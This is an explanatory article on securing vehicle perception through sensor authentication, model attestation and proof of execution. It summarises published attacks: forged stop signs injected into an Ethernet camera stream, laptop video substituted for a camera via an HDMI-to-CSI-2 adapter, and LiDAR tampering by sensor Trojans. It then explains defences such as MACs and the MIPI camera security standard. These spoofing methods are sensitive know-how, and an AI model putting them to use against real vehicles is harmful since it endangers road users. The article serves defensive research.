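# Trusted perception in vehicles: proving that sensor input is authentic and that the running model is the validated one

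## What trusted perception adds to a test score

A car with driver assistance or automated driving uses a perception model to turn data from cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects and their positions, such as a van ahead or a cyclist to the right. Other software plans a path from this list and operates the brakes and steering. The model is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that engineers set by training it on recorded driving. Before the car goes on sale, the manufacturer's engineers run the model on labelled test data and count how often it is right. This score is a large part of the case for putting the model on the road.

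Trusted perception is perception whose output comes with evidence, beyond a test score, that the sensor data is authentic, that the running model is the one the engineers validated, and that the output came from that model working on that data. This is a working definition, since the research literature has no settled one, and similar phrases have other meanings. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) uses "assured perception" to mean perception that copes with weather, hidden objects and sensor limits. Jackson, Kong and colleagues (2023) propose a car controller that issues a certificate, a kind of proof that its reading of the scene is accurate, which a much smaller program then checks. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Secure Perception*, the title phrase concerns attacks on the physical signal, which work even where the software, data and network are all secure.

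### The path of one camera frame

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. Light from the pedestrian passes through the camera's lens and falls on the image sensor, a grid of up to several million light-sensitive elements. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of 77 papers on the security and robustness of camera systems for autonomous vehicles, describes how the camera then produces and transmits a frame. A colour filter over the grid restricts most elements to one part of the spectrum. A readout circuit turns the measured light into digital values, often line by line, and other circuits on the same chip correct defective pixels and combine exposures to cope with bright and dark areas. The chip then sends the frame out as a stream of bits, typically in CSI-2, a format from an industry body called the MIPI Alliance. For longer cable runs, another chip converts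 the stream into a proprietary signal on a coaxial cable.

The cable carries the stream to an electronic control unit (ECU), one of the vehicle's computers, which unpacks it and passes it to an image signal processor. The processor fills in the missing colours, reduces the number of bits per pixel, and crops and scales the picture to the network's input size. The network returns a box around the pedestrian with a confidence value. The planning software finds that the box lies in the car's path and requests braking.

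An attacker can tamper with perception at almost every step. A projected image or a sticker on a sign changes the scene itself, and the camera accurately records the false scene. A device spliced into the cable can send frames that no image sensor recorded. An attacker can also exploit the scaling step in the image signal processor with a picture whose content changes when it shrinks, so the network receives a different image from the one a person would see in the original. Inside the ECU, an attacker can overwrite the weights, or change only a confidence threshold or the camera calibration. Malware can also replace the network's answer after the network has finished. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) uses braking for a pedestrian as its example of a decision that depends on such an answer.

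*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) groups eight kinds of attack on a car's vision system by whether they enter through the data, the model or the input. Substitution also happens without an attacker, for example when a workshop fits a replacement camera and skips the calibration, or when an update fails on some of the cars.

### Three claims behind one score

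Let M be the validated configuration, the exact software, weights, calibration and hardware that the engineers tested. If x is a frame, M(x) is the output, and the test score estimates how often M(x) is right when x comes from a genuine camera on roads like those in the test data. But the person in the car depends on the message y that reaches the braking software. The score applies to y only if y is M(x) for a genuine, current x.

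Input provenance is evidence of which sensor produced the data and when, and that nothing altered it afterwards. Model identity is evidence that the model in use, including its weights, pre-processing and settings, is the validated one. Proof of execution is evidence that a given output came from a given model and input. Engineers don't need this evidence on the test bench because they load the model and the recordings themselves. Nobody has that control on the road, so applying the test score there implicitly assumes that the sensor data is authentic, that the model is the validated one, and that the output came from running that model on that data.

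Authentic input, the validated model and correct execution are separate requirements, and any one can fail while the other two hold. If the right model correctly processes yesterday's recording of an empty street, its output describes that recording, not the road ahead. If a genuine frame goes through an unapproved model, the validated model's test score doesn't apply to the result, even if the calculation is flawless. Failed execution is the least obvious case, because the camera can be genuine and the approved weights in storage can pass every check while malware writes "no object" into the message to the brakes.

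Research on AI systems outside cars makes much the same division. *Laminator* (2024) describes a signed record that contains fingerprints of an input I, a model M and an output O, and states that O = M(I). *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses separate signed statements for the inputs, the model and the inference. The inference statement includes the other two, so tampering with the model or any input invalidates it. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) treats checking a model before it loads and proving that it produced an output as complementary layers, because the check assumes that the computer then runs the model correctly.

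### A fleet with 200 altered cars

Some invented numbers show what the missing evidence does to a score. A detector is right on 99.9% of test frames, and 100,000 cars carry it. In 200 of them the software has changed since validation, and nobody knows which 200. The test result covers the other 99,800 cars, or 99.8% of the fleet. For the 200 it supports no figure whatever. If every car processes the same number of frames and road conditions match the test, the share of frames for which the test can vouch is

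0.999 × 0.998 = 0.997002,

or 99.7%. The true share could be as high as 99.9002%, if the altered software happened never to make a mistake.

A fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 99.7% can triple the number of wrong frames, from one in a thousand to three, and two of those three would come from 0.2% of the cars. The 99.7% figure is an average across all the cars and doesn't describe any actual car, because each car either has the 99.9% accuracy or has no known accuracy.

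A more serious problem is that the average hides the pattern of the errors. A planner can tolerate an occasional missed frame because the next one usually contains the pedestrian again. If misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.001 to the tenth power, or 10⁻³⁰. The true chance is far higher because real misses cluster. A pedestrian in dark clothing, for example, is just as hard to detect a thirtieth of a second later. But whoever altered the software can deliberately drop the pedestrian from ten frames in a row, or from every frame at one particular crossing, and leave the rest of the output untouched, so the altered model could still score 99.9% on the original test set.

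### The cryptographic parts

The evidence for the three claims comes from a few standard tools, and most of the cases that follow combine them.

A hash is a short fingerprint, perhaps 256 bits, computed from a file of any length. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A carmaker can therefore record the hash of the approved weights at the end of testing, and a car can hash the weights in its own storage and compare 32 bytes instead of several hundred megabytes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that audits of conventional firmware already work this way, using a hash to identify the program the auditors examined.

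However, engineers often convert a trained network to lower-precision numbers so that it runs faster on the car's chip, and this changes the file's hash even when the network's behaviour has barely changed. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that companies which optimise or fine-tune a model each need their own integrity evidence, and that current checks cover the model file but not the rest of the execution environment. A car with the right weights but the wrong cropping step would pass such a check.

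A message authentication code (MAC) protects data on its way from one device to another. The camera and the ECU share a secret key. The camera computes a tag from the key and the frame and sends both the frame and the tag. The ECU repeats the calculation and compares the two tags. A device on the cable can change the frame, but without the key it cannot produce the matching tag. Because the camera and the ECU hold the same key, an accident investigator who finds a frame with a valid tag cannot tell from the tag which of them produced the frame.

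A digital signature solves that problem with two keys. The signer makes signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key that others can use only to check them. Packt's *Sensor authentication*, from a handbook on automotive security, describes how this works in a car. The ECU leaves the factory with a root public key for its sensors, and before accepting data it challenges the sensor to prove that it holds the right private key. Signatures need more computation than MACs. On the small microcontroller that Kiri and colleagues used, the signed proof took 230 milliseconds, while a camera at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. Automotive chips are much faster than that microcontroller, but the extra computation is still a reason to use signatures for the initial check of the sensor and MACs for the stream of frames.

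Freshness is assurance that a message is new. A recorded frame of an empty road keeps its valid MAC indefinitely, so a device could store such frames and replay them later when a pedestrian is in front of the vehicle. Two common remedies are for the camera to add an increasing counter or a timestamp to each frame, so that the ECU can reject any frame that is out of order or too old. A third is for the ECU to send a random number, called a nonce, and require it in the reply. Nonces suit an exchange at start-up, but there is no time to request each frame of video, so a counter is better there.

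The software that verifies the model's hash in the ECU depends in turn on whatever loaded it. This chain ends at the root of trust, which is the hardware, key or first code that every later check relies on and that engineers trust without checking. In a car, this is typically a small program in permanent memory and a key inside the chip. Secure boot starts there and refuses to run unsigned software, so a modified detector does not start. Measured boot lets the software run and records a hash of each part as it loads, so that somebody else can check the list afterwards. A manufacturer might reasonably want secure boot for the brakes and measured boot for a system that the driver can do without.

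A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor isolated from the main operating system. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes it as a hardware enclave that can give signed evidence of its initial state, the code it runs and the integrity of the computation. In a car, the music player and the phone connection might share a chip with safety software, and a TEE is meant to stop an attacker who breaks into the music player from reaching the camera key or the model check. ARM-designed chips do this with TrustZone, which divides the processor into a Secure World and a Normal World.

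Kiri and colleagues' test board has 64 kilobytes of secure working memory, which is too little even for their small image classifier, which needs 76. Moving all the inference code into the Secure World would also mean trusting all of it, 34,865 lines in their comparison, and a bug anywhere in it could expose the keys. Their design instead runs the model in a protected region of ordinary memory and leaves 1,523 lines in the Secure World.

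Attestation is a device's signed report of what it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the steps for grant evaluation, and the same steps could apply to cars. The processor hashes the program, the model weights and the security-critical settings in a chain. It signs the result together with a nonce and a timestamp, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An independent verifier then compares the report with reference values, which are the known good hashes that the responsible body published in advance. For a car, the verifier might be the manufacturer's server, which checks overnight whether the parked vehicle still has the approved detector.

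An attestation report establishes what was loaded, but Kiri and colleagues note that attestation "offers no guarantee over what the device subsequently computes." Their proof of execution adds that guarantee. The verifier sends a challenge and names the function to run. The root of trust monitors the run and aborts it if anything interferes. It signs a token only after a complete run, and the token ties together the challenge, the code, the public settings and the output. Because the code includes the routine that reads the sensor, the token also covers the capture of the input, and the verifier never needs the image.

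Kiri and colleagues report an overhead of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, on an inference that takes 1,161 milliseconds. They leave out the 230 milliseconds needed for the signed proof because any comparable secure system would also have to sign its output. For a device that doesn't already do so, the total overhead is about a fifth of the inference time. Their classifier takes more than a second per image, so the results don't show what the absolute timings would be in a car. The security argument assumes that the Secure World code has no vulnerabilities, and it excludes invasive changes to the hardware and deliberately induced faults. The proof also covers only what happens once the chip reads its input, so a false frame sent over the cable would still receive a valid proof unless the camera authenticates its own frames.

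### Trustworthy perception, the wider idea

"Trustworthy perception" is a more common phrase than "trusted perception" and has a different meaning. It belongs to the general discussion of trustworthy AI, where the concern is whether people have good reasons to rely on a model's output. Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, built a working system based on this idea and put a version of it in a research vehicle at RWTH Aachen University. They chose explanations, calibrated uncertainty and robustness as the measurable parts of trustworthiness.

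For explanations, the researchers mapped the detector's attention weights, which indicate how much each region of the camera and LiDAR data contributes to a detection. To test whether the maps were faithful, they blanked out the regions with the most attention. The detection score fell much faster than when they blanked out random regions, with an area under the curve of 12.2 against 52.2. For uncertainty, they adjusted the confidence values to match the actual rate of correct detections, which cut the calibration error from 11.6 to 1.0. For robustness, they hid whole sensor types from the model during training. Under ten kinds of corruption, such as fog, snow and missing cameras, the detector's average margin over a baseline model rose from 0.9% to 7.2%.

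These are real improvements, but none of them depends on where the data came from. If this detector receives a well-made forged point cloud containing a lorry, it will probably report a lorry with high confidence and produce an attention map that correctly highlights the forged points. The vehicle's display also includes a model card, which records the model's version and known limitations. The software itself supplies this card, so altered software can show the same one.

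The two ideas overlap in robustness. Training a detector to handle a missing camera helps whether mud or an attacker has covered the lens. Kühr and colleagues show on their own test rig that a sensor with a wide brightness range reduces the effect of a blinding attack.

The Aachen vehicle also illustrates why model identity deserves separate attention, even without an attacker. The robustness figures come from a detector that combines LiDAR with six cameras. In the car, the team switched off the camera branch, reduced the LiDAR grid from 180 × 180 cells to 128 × 128, trained the network further on their own recordings and converted it to lower-precision numbers. This version runs in 24.4 milliseconds on average. Beemelmanns and colleagues state that the prototype does not yet validate the robustness results for the combined sensors. A less careful team could easily have applied the published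 score to the modified version because it had the same model name.

### Accuracy first

Many engineers would give priority to reducing perception errors, which they see as the main problem, over preventing tampering, which they see as rare. A vehicle with a genuine camera and the approved model can still miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, even when every signature, freshness and attestation check passes. On this view, time spent on keys and certificates is time taken from improving the detector.

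The fleet example also supports them if one of the 100,000 cars is altered instead of 200. At worst, that car adds 0.001 percentage points to the fleet's share of wrong frames. A detector that halves the error rate in every car removes 0.05 points, fifty times as much.

In March 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), finished the first stage of an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust or mist. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system did not detect that its view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Nothing in the summary suggests a forged frame or an altered model, so in every one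 of these crashes the vehicle could have had valid cryptographic evidence for both its sensor input and its model. The agency moved the inquiry up to an engineering analysis, which according to Electrek covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

Few cases of tampering with perception on public roads are on record. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, written for two EU agencies in 2021, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues said that the security problems of AI in autonomous vehicles were still confined to theory and controlled experiments. Kühr and colleagues rated published camera attacks by impact and feasibility under ISO 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard. The one attack on the camera cable in their collection got the lowest of five risk levels, because it needs specially built equipment, a group of experts and access to within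 ten centimetres. Of the thirteen attacks they rated as high risk, twelve begin in the physical world, for example with lasers or projected images, and a message authentication code (MAC) on the cable stops none of those twelve. This is awkward for defenders of authentication, because the most readily available cryptographic tool protects the part of the path where the rated risk is lowest.

However, those ratings describe one attack on one car. A compromised software update can reach a whole fleet at once, and nobody can know what share of the cars has been altered without evidence from the cars. Dede and colleagues expected that wider deployment of automated driving could quickly change the assessment.

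The better reply to the accuracy-first view holds even without attackers. Ristea and Mavroudis split any claim that a system has a tested property into two assertions: some configuration passed the test, and the system in use is that configuration. They wrote about AI services on the internet, where a provider can change the model without changing its name, but the same reasoning applies to cars. If the second assertion is false, even an excellent test gives no information about the vehicle. They call a stable reference to the tested configuration "a necessary but not sufficient condition", which fully concedes the accuracy-first point, since applying a test result requires authenticity but the test must also be good.

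*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) shows that proving a model's identity does not make its test score reliable. It considers a model provider who must pass an audit, with cryptography to guarantee that the audited model and the deployed model are the same. A dishonest provider can satisfy that guarantee and still forge data to pass an audit that requires 99% accuracy with a model that reaches only 30% on new samples from the same distribution.

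In the Tesla inquiry, the dependence runs the other way, because accuracy can't be measured without knowing which software each car runs. Tesla developed an update to its software for detecting impaired visibility, and by its own analysis the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. To find out whether the update works on the road, investigators have to compare cars that have it with cars that don't, and NHTSA states that it had no information on when the update went out or which vehicles have it. The next stage will gather information on the status of updating vehicles, according to the agency's text in CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026). Tesla's own update records may well be enough for that. Attestation is worth adding where the records might be wrong, or where the regulator would rather not depend on the company under investigation.

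Records from the manufacturer help less when owners can install software themselves. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of comma.ai, whose add-on devices run the open-source driver-assistance program openpilot, after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles killed three people. In one fatal crash, in Louisiana in February, a car with a comma device hit a stopped emergency vehicle, and the company reported that the device appeared to be running third-party software (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The cause has not been established. If that software contained a different detector from comma.ai's, the crash is evidence about that detector, and a signed record of the software loaded on the device would let investigators identify it.

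## Forged frames on an in-vehicle camera network

In some cars, the cameras send video over an Ethernet network that other devices in the car share. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, used this to insert fake stop signs and red lights into a test car's video. The image-recognition software identified the signs and lights but had no way to tell that they had not come from the camera.

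### The test car and the attacker

The car was a KIA Niro with cameras, radars and LiDAR, and an Ethernet switch linked these sensors to a PC running experimental driver-assistance software. Its front camera, an Allied Vision Prosilica GT1930C, uses GigE Vision, a standard for sending video over Ethernet. GigE Vision has one protocol for controlling the camera, such as by setting its exposure or picture size, and another for streaming the pictures. An uncompressed frame of 1936 × 1216 pixels is about 2.35 million bytes, so the camera splits it into 263 packets of four or five rows each. A short packet before them gives the frame's number, size and time, and another after them marks the end of the frame.

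Peri and Wool consider a thief who wants the car to stop gently in order to steal it or its cargo. To send brake commands directly, the thief would need access to the CAN bus, the network that carries commands to the brakes and engine, which modern cars protect with a filtering gateway. The thief would also have to coordinate brakes, gears and engine in moving traffic. If the car detects a false stop sign, its own software sends the commands and coordinates the stop.

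The attacker must already control another ECU on the Ethernet network and use it to get between the camera and the driver-assistance computer, but needs no physical access to the car and no roadside equipment. Peri and Wool assume the ECU has been compromised and cite earlier attacks on infotainment systems and wireless connections as evidence that this is possible.

The receiver accepted the false frames because it had no way to verify who sent them. The camera and the computer share no secret key, and the packets carry no authentication tag. Frames and packets are numbered, but GigE Vision does not require the receiver to check that the numbers increase. The camera maker's default software does not check them, while a MATLAB toolbox reports an error when old frames arrive. An attacker who can read the stream can still pass that check by continuing from the latest number.

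### Whole frames, stripes and patches

In a whole-frame injection, the attack tool pauses the camera and sends the driver-assistance software a prepared picture of a different scene in place of the live view. The abrupt cuts at the start and end make the forgery fairly easy to notice.

A stripe injection leaves the camera running and replaces only a band of rows. The forged packets arrive before the genuine ones for the same frame, so the receiver assembles a picture of the real road with a strip of another street across it. A band of 135 rows, about a ninth of the picture, was enough for reliable recognition of the stop sign, and 65 rows were enough for the red light.

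Patch injection is the hardest forgery to notice. The tool takes a band from the previous genuine frame, adds the sign, and inserts the band into the current frame. The rest of the band is only a fraction of a second old, so the result looks like the real road with one extra sign.

Peri and Wool ran MobileNetV3, a small image-recognition network, on every frame and assumed that the car would stop if the network drew a box around the forged sign or light. The car did not brake in these tests. They show examples of each injection succeeding against the undefended camera, but their success rates come only from the tests of their defences.

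The team first tried detectors that only monitor the stream. Some check for odd frame numbers and timestamps, and others compare the colours or movement in consecutive pictures. On 10,000 pairs of frames from the team's own drives, the colour comparison caught every whole-frame stop sign without a false alarm. For a whole-frame red light, misses fell below 1% only when false alarms exceeded 5%, which at 20 frames a second means one false alarm every second. Against patches in a more varied public collection of driving videos, the colour and movement comparisons did no better than guessing, because such a small patch hardly changes the picture's overall colours or movement.

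### A frame width that changes at random

The defence that Peri and Wool propose makes the attacker guess. A separate device asks the camera for a slightly different width for each frame, chosen at random, and then checks that the frame arrives with that width. With b random bits per frame there are 2ᵇ possible widths, two pixels apart, so three bits give eight widths from 1936 down to 1922 pixels. The camera sometimes applies a change one frame late, and the check therefore accepts either of the last two widths requested. A forged frame of fixed width triggers an alarm only if it matches neither, which has the probability

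(1 − 1/2ᵇ)².

The team tested this on city streets and highways, by day and by night, with forged whole frames in half of the recordings.

| Random bits per frame | Possible widths | Predicted share caught | Measured share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 17% (294 of 1,764) |
| 2 | 4 | 56% | 43% (461 of 1,067) |
| 3 | 8 | 77% | 73% (762 of 1,040) |

Across the four driving conditions, the measured share of forged frames detected ranged from 16% to 19% with one bit, 39% to 44% with two and 69% to 75% with three. A single missed frame does little harm. Peri and Wool estimate that the software must detect the sign for at least 2.58 seconds to stop the car, or 52 frames in a row at 20 frames a second. With three bits, the longest undetected run was four frames, or 0.2 seconds at that rate. However, the team recorded at only 5 frames a second, so those four frames lasted 0.8 seconds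 in the car. At 20 frames a second, the width would have to change four times as fast, and whether the camera can keep up remains untested.

Peri and Wool give no false-alarm rate for the width check, although they recorded 22,361 genuine frames with varying widths. Because the check runs on every frame, even one false alarm in 10,000 frames would mean one about every eight minutes.

Forged stripes and patches raise no alarm, because the packet containing the frame's width still comes from the camera. The defence distorts them instead. The receiver lays the pixels end to end, so if each forged row is two pixels too long, every row starts two pixels further along than the one above, and the sign smears into a diagonal. Its colours can also change; one forged stop sign came out green. In tests with 204 photographs of stop signs and three random bits, the longest run of frames in which the forged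 sign was still recognised lasted 0.15 seconds at 20 frames a second.

The number of bits matters more for whole frames than for patches. With one bit, Peri and Wool calculate an average wait of about 15 million years before 52 forgeries in a row succeed. This figure applies only to stripes and patches, which must match a single width. The check accepts two widths for whole frames, so the same formula gives a wait of about a week, though the check would raise many alarms in that time. With three bits, both waits are far longer than the age of the universe.

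This defence relies on the attacker being unable to read the control channel. Peri and Wool acknowledge that an attacker who can read it can match each requested width and defeat the defence. The assumption is rather favourable to the defender, because in their own whole-frame attack the attacker pauses the camera with a control command, and so can already write to that channel. The width check also cannot detect a false roadside sign or a compromised camera, since the frame has the requested width in both cases.

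Peri and Wool say that an authenticated connection would be more comprehensive but much more complex. Their device has the advantage that it could be added to existing cars without changing the camera or the driver-assistance software. For new designs, building authentication into the camera link, as in the MIPI standard, seems better.

### Why a more accurate detector does not help

Even a perfect detector gives the wrong answer about the road when it correctly reads a stop sign in a forged frame. Further training cannot correct this, because the pixels in a good forgery are the same as those of a real sign.

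A more accurate detector can help the attacker. If the car stops only after 52 detections in a row, and misses are independent, a detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames has a 0.9⁵², or 0.4%, chance of completing the run. At 99% the chance is 59%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. These figures are a rough guide because real misses tend to cluster. The experiment showed the same effect on a small scale when some patches of the correct width failed because MobileNet did not recognise the sign.

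### Error checks and authenticity checks

Ethernet protects every packet with an error-detecting code. The sender's network hardware computes the code from the data, and the receiver computes it again to check for errors. A checksum, a simple code of this kind, adds up the bytes and keeps the remainder after division by 256. For the bytes 12, 200 and 45, the sum is 257 and the checksum is 1. If interference turns the 200 into 201, the receiver gets 2 instead of 1 and discards the packet.

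An attacker who changes the 200 to 90 adds up the bytes again and writes 147 as the new checksum. The receiver's sum is also 147, so the packet passes. A longer code or an ordinary hash has the same weakness, because the attacker can calculate it from the data alone. On Ethernet, the network hardware adds a valid code to forged packets too, so the attacker doesn't need to calculate it.

A MAC does not have this weakness, because its tag also depends on a secret key. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2005), a US government standard for one type of MAC, states that checksums and error-detecting codes are designed to detect only accidental changes, while a MAC is designed to detect deliberate changes as well.

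The random frame width is a weak authenticity check because an attacker has only eight widths to guess from and can find the right one by reading the frame. A guess at a 64-bit tag succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts, and reading earlier tags doesn't help.

### An attacker inside the sensor

Authentication shows that the data is as the sensor sent it, so it doesn't protect against a compromised sensor. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines this case. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during manufacture or distribution, and it can lie dormant until a particular condition triggers it. A tampered software update could have the same effect.

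Their attacker controls one sensor and has its data sheet and raw data, but has no access to the perception model or the other sensors, and may not know where on the car the sensor sits. The false data must keep the normal packet structure and timing, or simple checks at the receiver will flag it. The attacker can therefore change only the pixel values in camera data. In LiDAR data, the attacker can change the measured distances but not the beam angles.

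In a car that combines a camera with LiDAR, corrupting only the camera does little harm, but corrupting only the LiDAR is dangerous. In one program that combines the two, random errors of around 100 pixels in the camera's detections barely affected object tracking, while errors of around half a metre in the LiDAR's detections degraded it badly. In a simulation with Baidu's Apollo driving software, a false LiDAR object caused emergency braking on a clear road, and replaying recent LiDAR data in reverse order caused a crash into a stopped car.

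Hallyburton and colleagues also altered recorded drives from two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. With LiDAR alone, a false object made the software perceive a danger that did not exist in 97% of KITTI scenes and 100% of nuScenes scenes. Adding a camera reduced this to 56% and 36%. Tracking objects separately with each sensor and then comparing the tracks reduced it to 3% and 2%, but the software missed more objects. When the camera shows a car and the altered LiDAR data does not, the software discards the car as fake. The safety score counts only false dangers, so it does not measure the harm from an attack that hides a real car.

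These findings seem to contradict Peri and Wool, who tamper only with a camera. They argue that a second sensor would not help, because driver-assistance software reacts to a confident detection from any one sensor. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because Hallyburton and colleagues measured the tracking of solid objects, whose positions LiDAR can confirm. LiDAR cannot detect whether a traffic light is red, so the same car might well reject a forged pedestrian and accept a forged red light.

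### How realistic the two attackers are

Most car cameras, unlike the test car's, use the coaxial link that Kühr and colleagues describe, and an attacker elsewhere on the car's Ethernet network cannot simply insert packets into it. But Ethernet cameras are in production, and researchers have found similar weaknesses in them in several experiments. In *Convolutional Neural Network-based Intrusion Detection System for AVTP Streams* (2021), repeated packets from one recorded frame corrupted the video at the receiver. In *Hacking Automotive Ethernet Cameras* (2025), the security company PlaxidityX reports that in its own test of a production rear-view camera, the receiver accepted any packet that carried the camera's network address, and a recording could replace the live picture. The receiver was a computer standing in for the car's ECU.

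In *AEVisionLab*, Yeo, Garbelini and colleagues used cameras and ECUs from a BMW 3 Series on a laboratory bench. They delayed the rear camera's video by three seconds and stopped the front camera with a forged request. They also added a traffic cone to recorded video, but could not add one to live video because the BMW cameras compress their pictures. Extracting, decompressing and recompressing a frame took at least 54 milliseconds, and a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. Peri and Wool's patch attack avoids this work because GigE Vision sends uncompressed rows of pixels. Compression is a poor substitute for authentication, since faster hardware could process each frame in time.

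An attack over the in-vehicle network is therefore plausible in cars with unauthenticated Ethernet cameras, although none of these experiments covers every step from a remote break-in to the car braking. Yeo and colleagues wired their equipment into the link by hand, and one of their attacks failed, apparently because the camera controller did not forward a forged message.

Evidence for the Trojan attacker is harder to find. Hallyburton and colleagues worked with simulators and recorded data, and in the Apollo test their software intercepted LiDAR packets on the way to the computer. A MAC on that link would have stopped the attack as they ran it, but not the same attack from inside the sensor. Planting a Trojan requires access to a supplier or its updates, and that effort makes more sense for an attacker who wants to affect every car with the sensor than for one who wants to steal a single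 car.

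## The MIPI standard for authenticating cameras and their frames

Peri and Wool could forge frames because the camera and the computer in their test car shared no secret key. The MIPI Camera Security Framework, an industry standard, gives both ends of a camera link such a key. When the car starts, the camera proves its identity to the processor, and the two agree on new keys. The camera then adds message authentication codes (MACs) to its video, and the processor checks them. The standard covers sensors that send their data in CSI-2, as most car cameras and some LiDAR and radar units do. It would not directly fit Peri and Wool's camera, which does not use CSI-2.

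MIPI began studying the problem in 2019 and released the first three specifications in 2024. MIPI's chair said in the announcement that companies had relied on proprietary solutions until then (MIPI Alliance, 2024). Bosch, Mobileye, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and Sony were among the companies that worked on the standard.

### A laptop in place of the camera

Ordinary CSI-2 video is neither encrypted nor authenticated. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this with an adapter, available online, that converts HDMI (the signal between a laptop and a monitor) into CSI-2. An attacker disconnects the camera from a phone or another device, connects the adapter in its place and plays a prepared video on a laptop. The device receives a valid CSI-2 signal and processes the video as live footage from its own camera.

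The attack is harder in a car because a chip in the camera housing usually converts CSI-2 into a proprietary signal for the coaxial cable. The attacker would have to open the housing and fit the adapter in front of that chip, or obtain a matching chip. Still, Kühr and colleagues gave their cable attack the lowest risk rating partly because it needed specially built equipment, and a ready-made adapter weakens that reason.

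Under the MIPI framework, the adapter fails the start-up check because it has no credentials. An attacker could instead leave the genuine camera connected until it passes the check and then switch to the laptop, but the forged frames would lack valid tags because the attacker does not have the keys that the camera and processor agreed on.

MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* divides the work among four specifications. The versions and dates below come from MIPI Alliance's *Current Specifications*.

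| Specification | Version | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Camera Security | 1.0 (August 2024) | Authenticates the parts, sets up secure sessions and manages the security settings |
| Camera Security Profiles | 1.0 (August 2024) | Fixes a common set of options so that parts from different makers work together |
| Camera Service Extensions (CSE) | 2.0 (April 2024) | Adds MACs and optional encryption to the video |
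| Command and Control Interface Service Extensions (CCISE) | 1.0 (November 2025) | Adds MACs and optional encryption to the commands that control the camera |

### From credentials to session keys

For the handshake, MIPI adopted the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which the standards body DMTF developed for computer components such as processors and plug-in cards. In a car, the ECU sends requests and the camera responds. They first establish the protocol version, the functions each supports and the cryptographic algorithms to use. The next steps depend on whether the camera has a certificate or a pre-shared key.

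A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a specific device. An authority at the manufacturer signs the camera's certificate, and a root authority that the ECU already trusts signs the manufacturer authority's certificate. The ECU checks each signature up to the root. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the ECU also sends the camera a random number. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2024) explains that the camera's signed reply covers both this number and the earlier messages. The reply proves that the camera has the private key and that it sent those earlier messages.

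The two devices then need a shared secret that nobody on the cable can learn. DMTF's *PMCI Security SPDM 1.1 Preview WIP* (2019) describes a Diffie-Hellman exchange for this, modelled on the protocol that protects web traffic. A toy version works with remainders after division by 17. The camera secretly picks 6, computes 3⁶ = 729 and sends the remainder, 15. The ECU secretly picks 7, computes 3⁷ = 2,187 and sends the remainder, 11. The camera raises 11 to the power 6, the ECU raises 15 to the power 7, and both get a remainder of 8. A device on the cable sees only the 15 and the 11. With the large numbers used in real systems, nobody knows a practical way to work out the shared secret from what is sent. The camera also signs its part of the exchange, so a device in the middle cannot substitute its own number.

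Both sides derive several keys from the shared secret. According to DMTF's *Security SPDM 1.1 Overview WIP July 2020* (2020), each direction has its own key, so an attacker can't record a message from the ECU and send it back as if it came from the camera. The ECU reads and sets the camera's security parameters through this protected session, and the protected video can begin.

A pre-shared key is a secret that the factory installs in both devices. The devices derive their session keys from it, so the camera never has to compute a signature, which suits simpler sensors. But a workshop that replaces a camera must also install a matching key. If a manufacturer used one key for a whole model range, anyone who extracted it from one car could imitate a camera in any car in that range.

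A successful handshake shows which camera is connected, but not whether anyone has calibrated it. If a workshop fits a genuine replacement and skips the calibration, the handshake still succeeds. But a certificate can contain a key unique to one camera, so the ECU could detect the replacement and require calibration before using the video.

SPDM also allows the camera to sign hashes of its firmware. This could reveal a tampered update, which is one way Hallyburton and colleagues' attacker might get inside a sensor, but not a Trojan in the chip's circuits. DMTF warns that the ECU has to trust the code that produces these reports, and that a compromise of that code is undetectable. The camera also signs a reply to any correctly formed challenge, so an attacker who has it on a bench can send repeated challenges and try to extract the private key from measurements taken while it signs. The protocol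 leaves protection against this to the manufacturer.

### How the tags travel with the video

CSI-2 divides a frame into packets, typically one for each row of pixels. MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* compares the framework's two ways of adding tags. Service Extensions Packet (SEP) puts an extra header and footer around each packet or frame. Frame-Based Service Extensions Data (FSED) leaves the existing packets unchanged and adds up to three more to each frame. FSED is simpler, but it can send only one tag per frame. With SEP, engineers can choose to use one tag per message, per type of data in the frame, or per frame.

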